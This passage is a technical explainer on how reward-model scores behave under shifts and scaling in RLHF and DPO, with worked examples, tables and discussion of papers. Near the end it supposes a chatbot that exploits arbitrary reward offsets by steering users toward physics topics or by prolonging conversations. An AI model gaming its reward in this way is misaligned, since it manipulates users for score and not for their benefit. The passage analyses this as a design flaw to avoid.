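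Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y) − β Σ_y π(y | x) log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

The first sum is the average score. The second is the KL divergence from the reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty.

To find the best policy, define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logs gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Substituting this into the objective turns it into

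β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique best policy.

Adding a constant c(x) to every score for a prompt x multiplies each numerator and Z(x) by e^(c(x)/β), so π* stays the same. The 5 extra points for physics therefore don't affect it.

Multiplying the scores changes the trained model. Suppose the reference model produces the three sky responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β is 1.

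| Scores of A, B and C | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reference model* | *0.50* | *0.30* | *0.20* |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 7, 6, 5 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Halving the scores has the same effect as doubling β. A developer would get the last row from the rushed annotators described earlier, who see the same differences in quality as careful ones but with twice the noise. The developer's chatbot would give the wrong explanation, C, 10% of the time instead of 4%.

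Caution about noisy annotators doesn't justify this. With unlimited data, the developer knows the rushed annotators' choice probabilities exactly, so their noise doesn't make it any less certain that A is better than C.

The scale of the scores can even determine which response the trained model writes most often. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the log-odds between two responses under π* equal their log-odds under the reference model plus their score gap divided by β. If the reference model writes B three times as often as A, the log-odds of A over B are −1.10. If A scores 1 higher than B and β = 1, training raises the log-odds only to −0.10, so the trained model still writes B slightly more often. Doubling the gap would raise them to 0.90, and the trained model would write A more often.

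Developers can compensate for the overall scale by trying several values of β, but this doesn't correct for noise that differs between prompts. If people judge poetry half as consistently as arithmetic, the fitted gaps for poetry will be half as large for the same difference in quality. A β that works well for arithmetic will keep the poems too close to those of the reference model.

Noise is also why the data contain any information about the size of the gaps between rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that choices with logistic noise of a known size determine the sizes of these gaps, whereas error-free choices between single outcomes generally don't. If every annotator always chose A over B and B over C, scores of 2, 1 and 0 would fit as well as 2, 1.9 and 0, but the two sets lead to different policies.

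### Which uses survive which changes

The table shows whether the result stays the same when the scores change. In the last row, the change applies to only one of the reward models.

| Use of the scores | Add a constant for each prompt | Multiply all scores by one positive number | Apply any increasing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of n responses to a prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train with a KL penalty and fixed β | Yes | No | No |
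| Compare two models' average scores on the same prompts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compare average scores on different prompts | No | Yes | No |
| Accept responses that score above a fixed threshold | No | No | No |
| Pick the response with the highest total from several reward models | Yes | No | No |

Two models' average rewards are safe to compare when both models answer the same prompts, because each prompt's constant affects both averages equally. But if a developer tracks one chatbot's average reward from month to month and users start asking more physics questions, those 5 arbitrary points will make the chatbot appear to improve.

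Thresholds are the use of scores most sensitive to adding a constant to every score. Suppose a chatbot withholds any answer that scores below 1.5. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, it would withhold B and C, but with scores of 7, 6 and 5 it would show all three, including the wrong explanation. A developer can fix this by subtracting the average score of the reference model's responses to each prompt. The threshold then means "at least this much better than a typical response", which depends only on differences between scores. This still doesn't guarantee quality, since the best of several terrible responses could pass.

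Adding the scores of different reward models requires a common unit. Suppose response A scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, while response B scores 1 and 1.5. B has the higher total, 2.5 against 2. If the safety annotators had been twice as noisy, B's safety score would halve to 0.75, and A would have the higher total, 2 against 1.75. The trade-off between helpfulness and safety would then depend on the relative noise of the two groups of annotators, when it should be chosen deliberately.

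A "yes" in the table refers only to the ideal result. A constant that doesn't change that result can still make training harder. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that without a suitable baseline to subtract from the rewards, estimates based on sampled responses can vary so much that reinforcement learning becomes unstable. Earlier researchers used the score of a human-written response as the baseline, or shifted the scores to average zero.

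### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues use the harmless constant to avoid training a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gave

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from any score gap. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore replaces the reward model in the usual loss with the language model's own log-ratios. It minimises the average of

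−log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x))),

where y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one.

In effect, DPO picks one representative from each family of scores that differ by a constant per prompt, the one for which Z(x) = 1. In the sky example, Z is 4.71 and its log is 1.55, so subtracting 1.55 from the scores 2, 1 and 0 gives the representative 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every family has such a representative, so this choice doesn't restrict which preferences DPO can fit.

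*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that β log p(y | x), with no reference model, also provides a representative of every family. With β = 1, fitting this version to the sky data gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 instead of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04. The score gaps are identical, but the policy now maximizes a different objective, which rewards variety instead of closeness to the reference model.

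Gölz and colleagues show that DPO and the two-stage method lead to the same policy even when annotators disagree, if both use the same β. DPO therefore has the same properties as the fitted scores, such as ranking responses by Borda count when annotators compare all pairs equally often. This equivalence assumes that the models are flexible enough and that training finds the optimum, and results can differ in practice. In an experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the two-stage method's.

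DPO and the two-stage method share an objective even when the reference model strongly favours the worse response, as when it writes B three times as often as A. Yang and colleagues argue that the objectives differ in this case, and they are right that DPO's loss can fall while the model still prefers B. But they acknowledge that the same is true of the two-stage method, so this is a limitation of the shared objective. With unlimited Bradley–Terry data, DPO's loss is lowest when its predicted choice probabilities equal the true ones, which gives A log-odds of −0.10, as before.

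### Whether DPO has several solutions

A more serious objection is that DPO's loss can't have a unique minimiser if some response never appears in the data, as Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*.

Suppose annotators compare only A and B. The loss then depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, which should be (0.5 / 0.3) · e = 4.53. All of these policies have that ratio and therefore the same, lowest possible loss:

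| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for scores of 2, 1, 0 | 0.784 | 0.173 | 0.042 |
| Never writes C | 0.819 | 0.181 | 0 |
| Mostly writes C | 0.082 | 0.018 | 0.900 |

A chatbot that gives the wrong explanation 90% of the time can thus have a perfect DPO loss. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) proves that such solutions can give every compared response an arbitrarily small probability. It also gives conditions that rule them out. The solution is unique if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the responses in each pair come from a distribution that gives every possible response a nonzero probability.

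*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) states that the scores are determined up to one constant when the compared responses cover the whole response space. This condition is sufficient only if the comparison graph is also connected, as with any fixed list of responses. Drawing responses independently from a distribution that covers the whole space guarantees a connected graph, because every pair can then occur.

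No dataset can cover every possible text, so the mathematical objection is correct for a language model that can assign probabilities freely, but it isn't specific to DPO. A developer who uses two-stage training and compares only A and B also learns nothing about C's score. If the reward model happened to give C a score of 5.3, KL-penalised training would also produce a chatbot that writes C 90% of the time.

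Both methods depend on how a neural network generalises to C from similar responses. In the two-stage method, the reward model generalises in this way, then scores responses like C that the language model writes during training. In DPO, the language model's parameters determine C's probability, and nothing in the loss checks the result. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that found DPO's implied rewards generalise considerably worse than those of separate reward models when the data change.

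During DPO training, the probabilities of the chosen responses often fall along with those of the rejected ones. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that some decline is unavoidable, so it need not be a symptom of this problem. Averaged over the reference model's own responses, the change in log-probability equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the model changes. In the sky example, it is −0.25 even for the ideal policy. Developers often train the reference model on the chosen responses first, so the average for those responses has to fall. The decline is a concern only when the lost probability goes to responses like C that the data don't cover.

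Hong and colleagues propose replacing the Bradley–Terry model with Luce's formula, applied to a choice among all possible responses. This model always has a unique solution, but only because it assumes data that no annotator could provide. The proof also assumes that people could prefer only finitely many responses and that all others have a reward of minus infinity.

Their practical method compares each chosen response with the rejected one and with responses to other prompts, which it treats as bad answers. This adds useful information, since a pancake recipe is almost certainly a bad answer to a question about the sky. In their tests, DPO didn't give these mismatched responses much lower implied rewards than ordinary rejected ones, and the new method scored higher than DPO on public benchmarks. However, the reference model almost never answers a question about the sky with a pancake recipe,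 so a wrong score for one does little damage. C is more dangerous because it is fluent, relevant and wrong, and the mismatched responses provide little information about it. Comparing C with A or B would solve the problem directly.

### Rewards for each step

So far, each response has received one score, but in other tasks, such as steering a robot, the reward model scores every step, and people compare short clips by the total reward in each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, show that adding a constant to every step's reward can be harmful in this setting.

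If two clips each contain n steps, adding c to the reward for every step adds cn to both totals, so their difference and every choice probability stay the same. But the constant can change the best behaviour if the agent's actions affect when the task ends. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal. A 5-step route earns −5 and a 20-step route earns −20, so the agent should take the shorter route. If we add 2 points per step, the routes earn 5 and 20, and the best policy is to avoid the goal forever.

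In grid-world experiments with both simulated and human preferences, Knox and colleagues found that the usual model performed catastrophically without a correction for this problem. They suggest the problem may partly explain why researchers often make every episode the same length, since the constant then adds the same amount to every route's total reward.

Their preferred solution is to assume that people judge clips by regret, meaning how far the actions fall short of the best possible ones. Adding a constant to the reward can change which actions are best, so it would also change people's choices. But for complete responses to the same prompt, the regret model and the usual model make the same predictions, because both responses start from the same state and can earn no more reward after they end.

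### Whether the problem affects tokens and conversations

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a developer can treat each token as a step with its own reward. The 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues applies the Bradley–Terry model to the total rewards of two complete responses. Because the responses can differ in length, a constant added to every token's reward no longer cancels. If response A has 50 tokens, response B has 90, and A's total is 1 point higher, adding 0.01 per token gives A 0.5 points and B 0.9. A's lead shrinks to 0.6, and its chance of winning falls from 73.1% to 64.6%. A constant per token can therefore be detected from the preference data.

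The problem returns if the developer only pairs responses of equal length or cuts them all to the same number of tokens. The per-token constant then cannot be estimated from the data, but it can greatly change the trained model. With β = 0.1, an extra 0.01 per token multiplies the odds of writing B rather than A by e⁴, or about 55.

Comparisons of complete responses don't determine how the reward is divided among tokens. Let Φ be any function of the text so far that equals zero once the response is finished. If we add to each token's reward the value of Φ after that token minus its value before, the individual rewards change, but the intermediate terms cancel in the sum. The total reward of every response to a prompt x therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(x). This is another constant per prompt, so it doesn't affect the best policy.

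DPO again uses one of the equivalent reward functions, in which each token's reward is β times the log-ratio of its probabilities under the trained and reference models. Rafailov and colleagues tested these token rewards on a summary of a post about a job offer, after changing the salary in the summary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry level to management. The altered words stood out in the rewards. Token rewards are useful for finding errors, but the evidence comes from a few examples, and another equally valid reward function could assign the credit to different words. A developer therefore shouldn't discard half-written responses based on their total reward so far. It would be safer to finish each one several times and average the final scores.

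Adding the same constant to every reply's score can change the trained model when conversations contain several replies. Annotators usually compare two replies to the same message, so the constant doesn't affect these comparisons. Suppose each reply earns 1 point, so a conversation with three replies totals 3 and one with ten totals 10. Subtracting 2 from every reply's score changes these totals to −3 and −10. A chatbot trained to maximise the total would prolong conversations under the original scores and end them quickly under the new ones.

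The constant can also depend on the conversation so far. This is harmless for single replies because the chatbot doesn't influence the prompt, but in a conversation its replies affect what the user asks next. If every answer about physics gets an arbitrary 5 extra points, the chatbot can score higher by steering users toward physics. Developers can avoid both problems by asking people to compare whole conversations of different lengths that begin with the same message.
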